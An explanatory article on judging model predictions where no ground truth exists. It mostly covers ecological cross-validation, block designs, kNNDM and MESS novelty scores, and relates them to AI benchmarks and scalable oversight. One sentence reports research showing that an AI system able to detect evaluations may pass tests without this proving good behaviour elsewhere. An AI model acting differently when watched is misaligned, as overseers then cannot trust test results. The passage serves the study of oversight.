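# Validating AI outputs where no ground truth exists

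## What validation means when the answers are unknown

Validating a model means comparing its outputs with independently established correct answers, called the ground truth. A weather service checks a forecast against the next day's rainfall, and a bank checks a credit model against whether customers repaid their loans. But people mostly want predictions when they do not already have the answer, and sometimes the answer arrives too late or never. Ecologists and mapmakers faced this problem early because their models make predictions for unsurveyed places and unmeasured climates. AI developers now face it with systems that write proofs, diagnoses and research papers.

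The cane toad has been spreading through Australia since its introduction in 1935, and land managers want to know how far it will get. One way to estimate this is with a species distribution model, a statistical model that predicts where a species can live. It uses the places where people have recorded the species, the places where they looked and found none (or a sample of the surrounding landscape, if good absence records are lacking), and the environmental conditions at each to give every cell of a map a suitability score. *The art of modelling range-shifting species* (Elith, Kearney and Phillips, 2010) fitted such models to 1,183 presence records, 451 absence records and eight climate variables, including annual rainfall and the humidity of the warmest quarter, then used them to predict where the toad could live if Australia were 2.8 to 5.4 °C warmer. Most of the models produced similar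 maps for the present climate, but their maps for the warmer climate differed widely, and nobody could check which was right.

In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave language models 500 questions that had gone unanswered for at least two years on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. Automated checks, themselves run by language models, passed answers to 144 of the questions. The team got human verdicts on 91 of these answers, and 10 were judged correct. Nobody available could grade the other 53. Stronger models do not remove this difficulty, because they produce more plausible answers that a competent person still has to check.

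Validating outputs without known answers is harder when the tasks are longer. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark by Kim and colleagues, has AI agents write follow-up papers on fifteen open research problems. No reference answers exist, so the papers are graded against lists of conditions that scientists have checked. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports that nine agents produced 135 papers. Only 21 passed the integrity conditions, such as the requirement that reported numbers trace back to recorded outputs, and none passed the full set. These conditions catch many problems, but a paper can still reach a false conclusion even if all its numbers trace back to recorded outputs.

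### The verified region and its edge

The verified region is the set of inputs for which people have collected ground truth and checked the model. For the toad models, this is the set of climates that surveyors' records cover. For a language model, it is the kinds of question that come with an answer key. Interpolation is prediction between known cases within that region. Extrapolation is prediction for inputs that fall outside the range of the verified data or that combine values in ways the data doesn't cover. New combinations are easy to overlook. If every hot site in a survey is dry and every wet site is cool, a prediction for a hot, wet site is extrapolation, even though the survey includes other sites with the same temperature or the same rainfall.

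*Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) describes a continuum between predicting within the sampled area and predicting in a new region. Field data often come in clusters, and a large gap between clusters poses much the same difficulty as a new region, even though the gap lies inside the outer boundary of the samples.

Outside the verified region, the inputs X can change, and so can their relation to the correct answers Y. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs P(X) changes, but the relation P(Y|X) stays the same. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do it in cartoons. The correct labels still depend on the animal shown, but the pictures are unlike anything in the training set. Under concept shift, P(Y|X) itself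 changes. For example, when parliament amends the tax code, the old answer to a question about what the code requires becomes wrong, even though the question's wording is the same.

Concept shift often comes from an unmeasured variable. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) says it is prevalent in tabular data because of missing variables and hidden confounders. For example, two valleys may have identical climates but a predator may live in only one of them. A model given only climate data will give both valleys the same score.

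### Cross-validation and its scores

When researchers have too little data to set some aside permanently for testing, they use cross-validation. In the ten-fold version, they divide the data into ten parts, fit the model on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until each part has served once as the test set. They usually assign cases to the parts at random.

Four scores recur in this literature. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen presence a higher score than a randomly chosen absence; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. R² is the share of the variation in the measured values that the predictions account for; 0 is no better than always predicting the average and 1 is perfect. RMSE, the root mean square error, is the square root of the average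 squared error. It gives the typical error in the units of the measured quantity, with extra weight on large errors.

A model's score depends on how it is tested as well as on the model itself. Linnenbrink and colleagues cite a map of forest biomass in central Africa whose R² ranged from 0.14 to 0.53 depending on how the evaluators split the data. A random split only estimates average performance on future cases drawn in the same way as the old ones.

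The toad models show that this promise can fail elsewhere. Elith and colleagues compared their models with a mechanistic one, built from the toad's physiology (the temperatures at which adults can move about, how long ponds last for the larvae) without any records of where toads live. They ran MaxEnt, a common program for species modelling, twice on the same data, once with its usual settings and once with settings that force smoother curves. In cross-validation the usual version scored slightly higher, with an AUC of 0.82 against 0.79. But for the hot climate, the smoother version's map had a correlation of 0.78 with the physiological one, and the usual version's map only 0.30. Across all 24 models they compared, cross-validated AUC was a poor guide to agreement with the physiological forecast. Nobody can verify that forecast for a climate that has not happened, so it is not ground truth.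 But the two MaxEnt maps differ too much for both to be right, and their similar cross-validation scores did not reveal this.

### Four reasons why truth is missing

"No ground truth" covers several situations, and they call for different remedies.

Some predictions can be scored once the outcome is known, if the forecaster wrote them down, but the decision usually comes first. A conditional forecast, such as a map of toad distribution under a given warming scenario, can be tested only if something like that scenario comes about. Elith and colleagues made their hot climate by tripling the changes in a moderate projection, so quite possibly no one will ever observe it. The usual substitute is a retrospective study, which fits a model to old records and tests it on newer ones.

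The true answer can also exist today but be too expensive to collect, as with a forest that someone could go and measure. Linnenbrink and colleagues hold that an unbiased estimate of a map's accuracy requires a probability sample of the area, meaning test sites chosen at random, with a known chance of picking each one. Such samples are often infeasible, especially for projects built on large databases of opportunistic records. Later testing solves this problem completely if there is a budget for it.

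Validation is harder when the answer exceeds the judge's competence. The fact exists, and all the evidence may be available, but the judge cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes problems that span several specialities, where no single expert can confirm the answer. A cardiologist may still be able to rule out heart disease without knowing what the patient has, so part of the truth is available before the whole. Waiting helps only if the claim has consequences that a less expert judge can observe, such as a bridge that stands or a drug that works, or if better judges come along. Nie and colleagues rely on better judges coming along, and keep their models' answers on a public website for experts to review over time.

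Some questions, such as whether a research question is interesting or a compromise is fair, have no agreed factual answer, and no later test can supply one. Nie and colleagues excluded such questions from their collection by dropping any that their screening models did not classify as having an objective and verifiable answer. In practice, questions of fact and questions of standards are mixed. Reviewing an AI-written paper can involve checking whether its numbers match the log, which is a matter of fact, and whether it meets the bar that a scientist in the field would expect, which is partly a matter of standards. People can agree on a standard and measure against it, but this validates only conformity to the standard.

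### Why verified data cannot settle what happens outside them

Even where a fact does exist, no amount of verified data can make up for the missing part. Suppose we have verified that the correct answers at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 3, 5 and 7. The function f(x) = 2x + 1 fits these four points, but so does g(x) = 2x + 1 + x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), because the added product is zero at each of them.

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
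|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| g(x) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 33 | 131 |

Suppose the correct values are known only at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, and that two functions match them, f(x) = 2x + 1 and g(x) = f(x) + x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3). Both have an RMSE of 0 and an R² of 1 on these points, but they differ by 24 at x = 4, where f gives 9 and g gives 33. Multiplying the added product by a constant c makes the value at x = 4 equal to 9 + 24c, which can be any number. A new measurement of 9 at x = 4 would rule out g, but including a further factor of (x − 4) in the product gives a function that fits all five points and equals 131 at x = 5, where f equals 11. More data extend the verified region but don't determine the values beyond it.

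Most people will prefer f, with good reason, since simple relations have a decent record. But that preference is an assumption about the world that the four points do not contain. This is the old philosophical problem of induction, which applies to all prediction, including inside the region, where the two functions differ by about 0.56 at x = 1.5. The difference is that a researcher can check a prediction inside the region by taking another measurement of the kind already in hand, but has no such measurement available outside it.

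Functions like g also arise in practice. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained models for medical imaging, language processing and other uses, repeating the training with only arbitrary choices changed, such as the random seed that sets a model's starting values. The resulting models scored equally well on held-out data but behaved differently on stress tests, which used deliberately altered or unusual inputs. The training had produced several functions that agreed in the verified region, and chance had determined which one the developers got.

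*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) makes this point formally. The usual measure of concept shift takes the difference between the old and new relations between inputs and answers, and averages it over the inputs of interest. Where those inputs lie outside the old data, the old relation has no determinate value, so the average could be anything and no sample can estimate it. The paper instead pairs each new input with old inputs close to it and compares the answers across each pair. This makes the shift possible to estimate, but doing so requires some correct answers from the new region. The paper's bound on the error also requires a limit on how fast the model's predictions and the penalty for error can change.

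An AI system may also react to being tested. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proved that if a system can detect signs of an evaluation, good behaviour under a finite set of tests does not establish how it behaves elsewhere.

Every method for judging predictions outside the verified region adds an assumption, collects new verified answers, or does both. Block cross-validation, which holds out whole regions or periods, assumes that predicting from some known blocks to others resembles predicting from the known to the unknown. Novelty scores, which measure how far a new case lies from the data, assume that error tends to increase with distance. A surveyor or specialist can supply verified answers for a few cases, but applying the result to the rest requires either choosing those cases at random or making another assumption. An assumption based on measured physiology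 is better supported than a mere preference for smooth curves, because its support comes from outside the distribution records. Elith and colleagues concede that choosing how smooth to make the curves is not a precise science, because the choice can't be tested in unsampled environments.

### From toads to general AI systems

AI researchers study the same problem as scalable oversight, which covers methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot reliably judge unaided. The supervisor may be a person, another model or a whole procedure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) meant making effective use of limited human oversight in training, where the difficulty is mostly that correct answers take a lot of effort to obtain. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language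 Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) meant supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires, where the difficulty is that the judge is no longer competent to assess the output.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes proposals that include debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a weaker judge, and decomposition, which splits a hard question into parts that people can check. Researchers can test these methods by sandwiching, in which non-experts use them to answer questions and experts then grade the answers. Success again shows only that a method works where answers can be verified. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no documented case of a leading AI developer using such protocols in production.

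Ecologists have the longer record of testing predictions beyond their data, but their tests rely on features of models like the toad models, which have eight measured inputs with known ranges, a file of every training record, and one kind of output. A general AI system accepts any text, its training data are vast and mostly unpublished, and its answers range from a date to a forty-page proof. Which tests of extrapolation still work for such a system?

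## Holding out whole blocks of data

Block cross-validation is the simplest test of extrapolation that ecologists use, and it changes only how they split the data, not the model. They hold out a whole group of cases at a time, such as every record from one region, decade or herd, then train the model on the rest and test its predictions for the held-out group. The test needs no correct answers beyond those already in the dataset. Ecologists and statisticians disagree about how much to trust its scores, and much of the disagreement is about how far the held-out cases should be from the training data.

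### Why random splits flatter a model

Nearby places tend to be alike, which statisticians call spatial autocorrelation. For example, two forest plots a kilometre apart usually have similar soil, rainfall and logging history, so they also hold similar amounts of wood. Statisticians measure spatial autocorrelation with a variogram, a graph of how much pairs of measurements differ against the distance between them. The curve typically climbs and then levels off at a distance called the range of the autocorrelation.

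A random split scatters the test plots among the training plots, so nearly every test plot has a training plot close by. A model can then score well by roughly copying the values of nearby training plots. The score is fair for new plots that lie equally close to old ones, but too high for a valley that nobody has surveyed. *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure* (Roberts, Bahn and colleagues, 2017) describes the same effect in data with other kinds of structure. An antelope population is usually about as large as it was the year before, hyenas in one clan move together, and closely related species have similar traits.

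A model can also pick up such a pattern through a predictor unrelated to its cause. Roberts and colleagues imagine a lizard that spread gradually through an archipelago from a single island, so its distribution reflects that history. Climate also changes gradually across the archipelago, so a model can use climate variables as a stand-in for position and fit the records even if climate doesn't affect the lizard. A random split can't expose the mistake, because climate and position are related in the same way in the training and test data. In another archipelago they may be related differently, and the model would then fail.

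The usual diagnostic, checking for autocorrelation in the residuals (the gaps between measured and predicted values), can miss this too. Once a non-causal predictor accounts for the spatial pattern, the residuals appear uncorrelated. Regression methods that allow for correlated errors help only partly. In a simulation of 50 species, Roberts and colleagues found that a regression allowing for relatedness chose the right model in 60% of runs, against 12 to 18% for methods that ignored relatedness, but its estimates of error were still too low.

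### Four ways to divide the data

blockCV, a free package for the R programming language, automates the main designs. Its tutorial uses 500 records of a simulated species in Australia, 243 presences and 257 absences.

To make spatial blocks, the user lays a grid of squares or hexagons over the map, each 350 km across in the tutorial. The blocks are then assigned to five folds, which take turns as the test set, either at random or in a pattern such as a checkerboard. Blocks of equal size can hold very different amounts of data, so the package tries many random assignments and keeps one that balances presences and absences across the folds. When the tutorial instead groups the records into five compact clusters, one fold ends up with 27 absences and 3 presences, too few to give a stable AUC.

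Buffered leave-one-out cross-validation tests one record at a time. The user picks a record, discards all other records within a chosen radius of it, fits the model to what remains and predicts the chosen record. Every test record is therefore at least that radius away from the training data. The method requires fitting one model per record, which means 500 fits for the tutorial's species.

Group blocks follow an existing label in the data, such as site, patient or animal. Roberts and colleagues used satellite-collar data from 43 female elk in Alberta to model which places elk prefer. When they split the position fixes at random, so that every elk appeared in both the training and the test data, the model seemed outstanding. Holding out whole elk gave lower scores that varied more from fold to fold. The scores did not fall further when the held-out elk also had home ranges separate from those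 of the training elk, which suggests that the individual animal was the right unit to hold out.

To make environmental blocks, the user puts all the predictors on a common scale and clusters the records by those values, without using location. The user then holds out one cluster, such as the hot, dry sites. Sites in the same cluster may be hundreds of kilometres apart, and a hilltop and the valley below it can fall in different clusters.

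The main contribution of Roberts and colleagues is to separate these designs, which test different things. Blocking by dependence structure holds out places, periods or groups, and measures how well a model predicts for new ones. Blocking in predictor space holds out ranges or combinations of the predictors, and measures how well the model predicts under unfamiliar conditions. The two tests differ because a new valley may have a climate already covered by the training data, and the climate may also change in a valley the model was trained on.

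| | Familiar conditions | New conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Same places, periods or groups | Random split | Environmental blocks |
| New places, periods or groups | Blocks by place, period or group, with every climate still present in training | Blocks that separate both |

Roberts and colleagues compared both kinds of blocking on Douglas-fir records from western North America, using a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Environmental blocks lowered the AUC, but large spatial blocks lowered it much more. The residuals showed practically no autocorrelation beyond about 220 km, yet the AUC kept falling as the gap between training and test data grew far past that distance. They think the most likely explanation is that competitors, diseases and local genetic adaptation differ from region to region in ways the climate variables do not capture. That would be concept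 shift from unmeasured variables, and a purely environmental split would largely miss it because its training and test blocks can be interleaved on the map.

### How large the blocks should be

The range of the autocorrelation sets a minimum block size. Valavi's *Package 'blockCV'* offers an estimate of this range as an initial distance scale for designing the folds. Roberts and colleagues used artificial landscapes, where they could calculate the true error, to test how much larger than this minimum the blocks need to be.

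They generated 100 landscapes, each a grid of 50 by 50 cells. The abundance of a species in each cell depended in complicated ways on four environmental variables that varied smoothly across the grid. To measure the true error, they fitted a random forest to each landscape and used it to predict the other 99. They then estimated the error for each landscape using only data from that landscape, by several methods: testing on the training data, random splits, blocks of 10 by 10, 20 by 20 and 25 by 50 cells, and buffers of radius 5, 8 or 10 cells.

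Testing on the training data and testing on random splits both gave error estimates that were much too low. Estimates from blocks and buffers were far closer to the true error, especially after the team removed test cells whose environment had no counterpart in the training data. Researchers already knew that blocked tests give larger error estimates than random ones, but few studies had shown that the larger estimates are more accurate.

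Autocorrelation in the residuals extended about 10 cells. A buffer of that radius was enough, but blocks had to be substantially larger. Much of the difference arises because a buffer keeps every test cell the full distance from the training data, while a block leaves its outer cells close to it. In a 10 by 10 block surrounded by training data, even the innermost cells are only 5 cells from the nearest training cell. In a 20 by 20 block, only the four central cells are 10 away.

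Blocks can also be too large. If one block covers the whole north of a study area, it may contain all the cold sites. Holding it out then forces the model to extrapolate to cold conditions, even if its users only want predictions for familiar climates. Large blocks also leave less data for training. Roberts and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce these problems. If temperature changes mainly from north to south, blocks can be long in that direction and narrow from east to west. A modeller can also assign many medium-sized blocks to folds in a repeating pattern, so that each fold contains a mixture of climates.

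If the autocorrelation extends over more than half the width of the study area, no size or arrangement of blocks makes the test data independent. The same is true of tracking data from animals that all move as one herd, however many positions their collars record.

### Maps of forests, worms and leaves

The central African biomass map, whose R² varied so much with the test, comes from a 2020 paper by Ploton, Mortier and colleagues, *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*. They wanted to explain why two widely used maps of tropical forest carbon showed opposite regional patterns in central Africa, even though both had good validation scores.

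Ploton and colleagues had inventories from 113 logging concessions in five countries, covering 11.8 million trees in more than 190,000 plots. They averaged the plots within one-kilometre squares and removed unreliable squares, which left 28,225. A random forest then predicted the biomass of each square from nine satellite measurements of reflected light and 27 variables for climate, terrain and soil. Biomass was correlated between places up to about 120 km apart.

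| Test | R² | Typical error (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ten-fold split | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| 44 spatial clusters, each up to 150 km across | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| Buffered leave-one-out, no buffer | 0.50 | – |
| Buffered leave-one-out, 50 km | about 0.15 | – |
| Buffered leave-one-out, beyond 100 km | near 0 | about the same as predicting the average |
| Always predicting the average | – | 82 |

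With the spatial clusters, the model's error was only 5.5% smaller than the error from ignoring all 36 predictors and always predicting the average.

Two further experiments help explain the random split's good score. Ploton and colleagues fitted a second random forest using only the geographic coordinates of each square, and it did about as well as the first at every buffer distance. They also predicted the coordinates from the satellite and environmental variables, with a typical error of about 25 km. The model could therefore use these variables to locate a square roughly and assign it the biomass of nearby training squares. Checking the residuals would not have revealed the problem, because they showed no spatial pattern even under the random split.

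The buffers might have lowered the scores simply because they left the model without training data from similar environments. To prevent this, the team used only test squares whose conditions fell within the range of the remaining training data even with the largest buffer. This check can miss new combinations of values, but it makes that explanation much less likely. The finding depends on the satellite variables the team chose, and they accept that other ways of processing the images might work better. They could not run the same test on the two published carbon maps because the reference data were not public.

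The model behind a global map of nematodes, the tiny worms that live in soil, used 73 predictors and had a reported R² of 0.86 from a random split. Using the map's data, Ploton and colleagues got 0.8 from coordinates alone. The high score is therefore poor evidence that the 73 predictors matter to nematodes, though they may still matter.

In *Assessing and improving the transferability of current global spatial prediction models*, Ludwig, Moreno-Martinez and colleagues (2023) re-examined published global maps, including the nematode one. According to Linnenbrink and colleagues, the R² fell from 0.46 with a random split to 0.19 with a spatial split for nematodes, and from 0.62 to 0.30 for specific leaf area (the area of a leaf relative to its dry weight). The nematode figure of 0.46 is already far below the map makers' 0.86, so only the drop between the two splits is evidence about the effect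 of blocking.

Ludwig and colleagues also tried to improve the models by keeping only the predictors relevant for spatial prediction. The models then transferred better and performed no worse in densely sampled areas. This makes sense, because a predictor that mainly encodes location is useful next to a training site but misleading far away. Even with this change, the researchers could not produce a reliable global map without gaps.

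### The objection from sampling theory

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) argue in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* that the case for blocking confuses spatial independence with the independence that comes from random sampling. A map's accuracy covers all its cells, and nobody can visit them all, but a surveyor can estimate the map's RMSE from a random sample. Classical sampling theory shows that this works however strongly neighbouring cells resemble each other. Some test cells will lie next to training cells, in about the same proportion as on the whole map. Random sampling provides the independence needed, so test sites can be close to the training data.

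Spatial blocks and buffers exclude cells near the training plots from the test, so they mainly measure error on the harder part of the map. Suppose 80% of a map's cells lie near a training plot, where the RMSE is 10 tonnes per hectare, and 20% lie far away, where it is 30. The RMSE of the whole map is √(0.8 × 10² + 0.2 × 30²), or about 16. A random split of tightly clustered plots gives 10 because it tests only nearby cases, while a split into large blocks gives nearly 30 because it tests mostly distant ones.

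To see how large the bias can be, Wadoux and colleagues treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon basin, 928 by 1,642 km, as the truth. They drew 500 training cells from it, fitted a random forest with 28 predictors, and compared error estimates from several methods with the model's actual error over the whole map. They repeated this 500 times for each of three sampling patterns: an even grid, a random scatter and clusters.

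Testing on a separate random sample gave unbiased error estimates for all three patterns. Randomly splitting the training cells gave nearly unbiased estimates for the grid and the scatter, but understated the error for the clusters. Spatial folds overstated the error in every case, and buffered leave-one-out overstated it severely.

The buffer did poorly because it measured performance at distances that hardly any user of the map would face. With 500 points scattered at random over an area of that size, the average cell is only about 28 km from the nearest point. The buffer had a radius of 350 km, slightly more than the range of the autocorrelation, and a circle of that size covers about a quarter of the study area.

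This is a strong argument against blocking automatically, and Roberts and colleagues had already accepted that random splits can be fair when a model will predict only within the places and groups it was trained on. The argument is weaker against Ploton and colleagues, whose plots formed dense clusters with large unsampled areas between them. They also wanted to know whether satellite data can predict biomass where nobody has measured it, which the average error over a map does not show. Wadoux and colleagues reply that it is unclear what validating a mapping model means if it differs from validating the map. But the comparison with the coordinates-only model gives it a meaning, because it separates the contribution of the predictors from that of nearness.

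Wadoux and colleagues say that when nobody can collect a random sample of test sites, an ordinary random split may still come close to the true accuracy, but that nobody can verify this in practice.

### Matching the test to the use

Random splits can test at distances that are too short, and blocks at distances that are too long. Nearest neighbour distance matching, which Carles Milà and colleagues proposed in 2022, chooses distances that suit the intended use. Their version tested one record at a time, which made it very slow for large datasets. *kNNDM CV* (Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to ordinary folds.

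Their method, k-fold nearest neighbour distance matching or kNNDM, compares two sets of distances. One contains the distance from each location on the map to its nearest training point. The other contains the distance from each held-out point to the nearest point that remains in training. Let G_use(r) be the share of map locations with a training point within distance r, and G_test(r) the corresponding share of held-out points. The mismatch between them is

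W = ∫ |G_test(r) − G_use(r)| dr.

For example, four map locations might be 5, 20, 60 and 115 km from the nearest training point, while a random split gives four held-out points distances of 2, 3, 5 and 10 km. When both lists have the same length, W is the average absolute difference between their values, paired in sorted order. Here it is (3 + 17 + 55 + 105)/4 = 45 km. A split with distances of 10, 25, 50 and 95 km matches the map locations much more closely, with a W of (5 + 5 + 10 + 20)/4 = 10 km.

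The program first tests whether the training points cluster relative to the prediction area. If they don't, it returns a random split. Otherwise it groups the points into clusters, trying up to 100 different numbers of clusters between k, the number of folds the user wants, and the total number of points. Fewer, larger clusters give longer test distances. For each number, the program merges the clusters into k folds and calculates W. It then keeps the division with the smallest W. With 4,000 clustered points, this method cut the time for assigning folds and training the models from 4.8 days to 1.2 minutes.

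Linnenbrink and colleagues tested kNNDM on an artificial variable for the Iberian Peninsula, with 100 training points in each of five sampling patterns and 100 repeats. kNNDM estimated the error reliably for every pattern. Random splits failed on clustered points, and spatial folds overstated the error in almost every case. The mismatch W accounted for 66% of the variation in the difference between the estimated and true RMSE.

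In a second test, with 5,000 points and a biomass map of Europe, W accounted for only 28% of the variation, and kNNDM underestimated the error for strongly clustered points. The team suspects that over a whole continent, differences in the predictors matter as well as distance on the ground. In the Iberian test, two folds gave the best match in distance for heavily clustered data but overstated the error, probably because each model was trained on only half the data. Four or six folds worked better.

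The method requires a known prediction area and a new evaluation whenever that area changes. Another approach keeps the same folds but reweights the test cases. If distant cells make up 20% of the map but only 5% of the test cases, each distant test case can count for more in the average. Linnenbrink and colleagues call both approaches prediction-domain adaptive evaluation.

### Four sampling designs in the Amazon

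In May 2026 Linnenbrink and colleagues reran the Amazon experiment with two more sampling designs, four in all. They again predicted biomass with a random forest and 28 predictors, including climate and satellite variables, and compared each estimate of the RMSE with the true RMSE over the whole prediction area. The training points were scattered at random in the first design, were missing from some parts of the area in the second, and formed clusters in the third. In the fourth, they all lay in one region and the model had to predict for another. The team repeated each design 100 times.

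In the random scatter, the distances from map cells to training points were similar to those between training points. The two sets of distances differed more for the gaps, more still for the clusters, and most for the separate region. Distances in predictor values mostly followed the same order.

For randomly scattered points, the random split gave a good estimate and spatial blocks overstated the error, as Wadoux and colleagues had found. When the samples left gaps, random splits tended to understate the error. The matched split, made with kNNDM, was reliable for the first three designs, so a modeller using it would not have needed to decide beforehand which side of the dispute applied.

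The matched split failed in the fourth case, where the model had to predict for a separate region. Both it and the spatial blocks reproduced the distances much better than a random split did, but they still underestimated the error. The estimates were closer to the true error when the team counted only the cells inside the area of applicability, where the predictors resemble those in the training data. The matched split therefore gave a usable error estimate for only part of the new region.

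The experiment used one region and one kind of model, and its "truth" was a map made by a model. The team could calculate the real error against that map exactly, so they could compare ways of estimating it. But a modeller can't use the results to predict how large the shortfall will be on another continent.

### Conditions that no split can imitate

Every split rearranges cases already collected, which limits, among other things, the distances it can test. If all the training points lie within a region 200 km across, no held-out point can be more than 200 km from the rest, so no arrangement of folds can reproduce the conditions of a prediction 500 km away. Linnenbrink and colleagues say that matching is most likely to be impossible when a model is transferred entirely to a new area.

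Held-out blocks also cannot test a model at predictor values outside the range of the data, even if the gap between the training and test blocks is as large as the gap between the data and the conditions to be predicted. Suppose the number of lizards on a plot rises by two for every degree above 10 °C, but no lizard survives above 28 °C. The surveyed sites run from 10 to 25 °C. A modeller fits a straight line to the sites below 20 °C and tests it on the hotter ones. The line correctly predicts 30 lizards at 25 °C, so it extrapolates successfully by five degrees within the surveyed range. At 30 °C, five degrees beyond the hottest site, it predicts 40 lizards, but the true number is zero. Any other split of these data would have given the same perfect score, because none of the sites is hot enough to reveal the survival limit.

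Roberts and colleagues also point out that under new conditions the predictors may be correlated in new ways, or species may interact differently, and that blocking does not address either problem. Using blocks in space to judge a forecast in time also assumes that a place that warms will become like places that are already warm. But a place that warms within a century will not have had the thousands of years that an already warm place had to acquire its present mix of species.

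Blocks can still show how quickly a model's predictions get worse as it extrapolates further. Roberts and colleagues recommend looking at particular folds when the goal is extrapolation. The fold with the hottest sites, for example, resembles a hotter future more than the others do, and averaging its score with the coldest fold's hides the relevant result. They also suggest repeating the test with larger and larger blocks to find the forecast horizon, the point at which predictions stop being useful. In the central African forests, a user who needed an R² of at least 0.3 would have reached that horizon before 50 km.

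For the cane toad, the equivalent would be to hold out the hottest surveyed sites and test each model on them. A model that fails this test is a poor choice for mapping a hotter Australia. Even a model that passes would remain untested for the hottest places in the forecast for 5.4 °C of warming, because they are hotter than anywhere in the records.

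## Measuring how far a new case lies from the data

Splitting the existing records cannot test a prediction for a place hotter than any in the existing records, but a modeller can at least identify such places. This requires no correct answers, only the predictor values, which the modeller has for every cell of the map. Ecologists use novelty scores, which measure distance from the data. They have defined this distance in several ways, and each definition misses some kinds of novelty.

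### MESS: one variable at a time

Elith and colleagues introduced the multivariate environmental similarity surface, or MESS, in their paper on the cane toad. MESS compares each cell of a map with a reference set of sites, usually the training records. For each variable, the program finds the lowest and highest reference values, min and max, and the percentage f of reference sites with a value lower than p, the value at the new site. It then scores the variable with one of four formulas, which Silva, Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Digital soil mapping including additional point sampling*, set out in full:

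| Position of the new value | f | Score for the variable |
|---|---|---|
| At or below the lowest reference value | 0 | 100 × (p − min)/(max − min) |
| In the lower half of the reference values | above 0, up to 50 | 2f |
| In the upper half of the reference values | from 50 to below 100 | 2 × (100 − f) |
| Above the highest reference value | 100 | 100 × (max − p)/(max − min) |

The MESS value of the site is the lowest of these scores across all the variables.

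In the two middle rows, the score depends on where the value ranks among the reference values. A site at the median of the reference set has an f of 50 and scores 100, the maximum. If 95% of the reference sites are cooler than the new one, its temperature scores 2 × (100 − 95) = 10. In the outer rows, the score is zero or negative, and its size shows how far the value lies outside the reference range, as a percentage of that range.

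Suppose the reference temperatures run from 10 to 30 °C and a new site has 34 °C. Every reference site is cooler, so f is 100 and the temperature scores 100 × (30 − 34)/(30 − 10) = −20. The site's MESS value is the lower of its temperature and rainfall scores, so it is −20 if the rainfall is typical and scores 100, but −45 if the rainfall scores −45. Averaging the two scores would give 40 in the first case, and the map would not show that the site is hotter than any reference site.

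The minimum doesn't show how many variables are out of range, so *r.mess*, a tool in the free mapping program GRASS, can also map the number of variables with negative scores and the sum of those scores. The original software maps the variable with the lowest score, so a modeller can see whether a region is novel because of its heat or its dryness.

Elith and colleagues used MESS mainly to find where they needed to look closely at their models' behaviour. It showed that some of the toad models had to extrapolate even for Australia's present climate. They suggest that modellers could also use it to mask unreliable parts of a map, or as a measure of uncertainty.

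A single odd record can change the result. If a site with a faulty reading of 40 °C is added to 200 reference sites between 10 and 30 °C, the site at 34 °C falls inside the range. About 99.5% of the reference sites are cooler, so its temperature scores 1 instead of −20. To limit this problem, *Niche Conservatism Shapes Invasion Patterns of Opuntia Species*, a study of invasive prickly pears, drops the top and bottom 0.5% of reference values for each variable before calculating MESS. Trimming also discards genuine extremes, which may be the most informative records for a forecast of a hotter climate.

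### Familiar values in new combinations

MESS is calculated from each variable separately, so it can't detect a new combination of familiar values. Suppose the reference sites have an average temperature of 20 °C with a standard deviation of 5 °C, and an average rainfall of 1,000 mm with a standard deviation of 250 mm. Temperature and rainfall have a correlation of −0.9, so hot sites are usually dry. Two new sites both have a temperature of 25 °C, but one gets 750 mm of rain, which is typical of hot sites, and the other gets 1,250 mm.

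If both variables follow a bell curve, about 84% of the reference sites are cooler than 25 °C, 16% are drier than 750 mm and 84% are drier than 1,250 mm. Each of these values scores 32, so both sites have a MESS value of 32, even though the data may contain no hot, wet sites.

Zurell, Elith and Schröder (2012), in *Predicting to new environments*, show how such gaps can lead to wrong predictions. They simulated a species that prefers moderate temperatures and becomes more common as woodland cover increases. Their 1,000 samples covered the full range of both variables but left out some combinations. They then fitted a generalised additive model, which adds up smooth curves, and boosted regression trees, which add up many small decision trees.

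When the samples covered every combination, both models recovered the true pattern. When some combinations were missing, the additive model continued its curves into the gap, while the trees repeated the value from the last known site. The trees' predictions were wrong at high woodland cover, especially where the temperature was also far from the species' optimum. The usual plots of a model's behaviour did not show the error, because they vary one variable and hold the others at their averages. The additive model did better because the simulated species happened to follow the kind of curve it continued, so Zurell and colleagues don't conclude that additive models extrapolate better in general.

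One method divides each variable into bins, five by default, and marks as novel any combination of bins that contains no reference site. In a test on black grouse in Switzerland with six environmental variables, two models gave similar maps for 2001 but very different ones for 2100, under a scenario with 7.7 °C of warming. They disagreed mainly in the areas marked as novel. The drawback is that six variables with five bins each make 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, so a dataset of a few thousand records leaves most of them empty. A site can then count as novel merely because it lies just across a bin border.

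### ExDet separates two kinds of novelty

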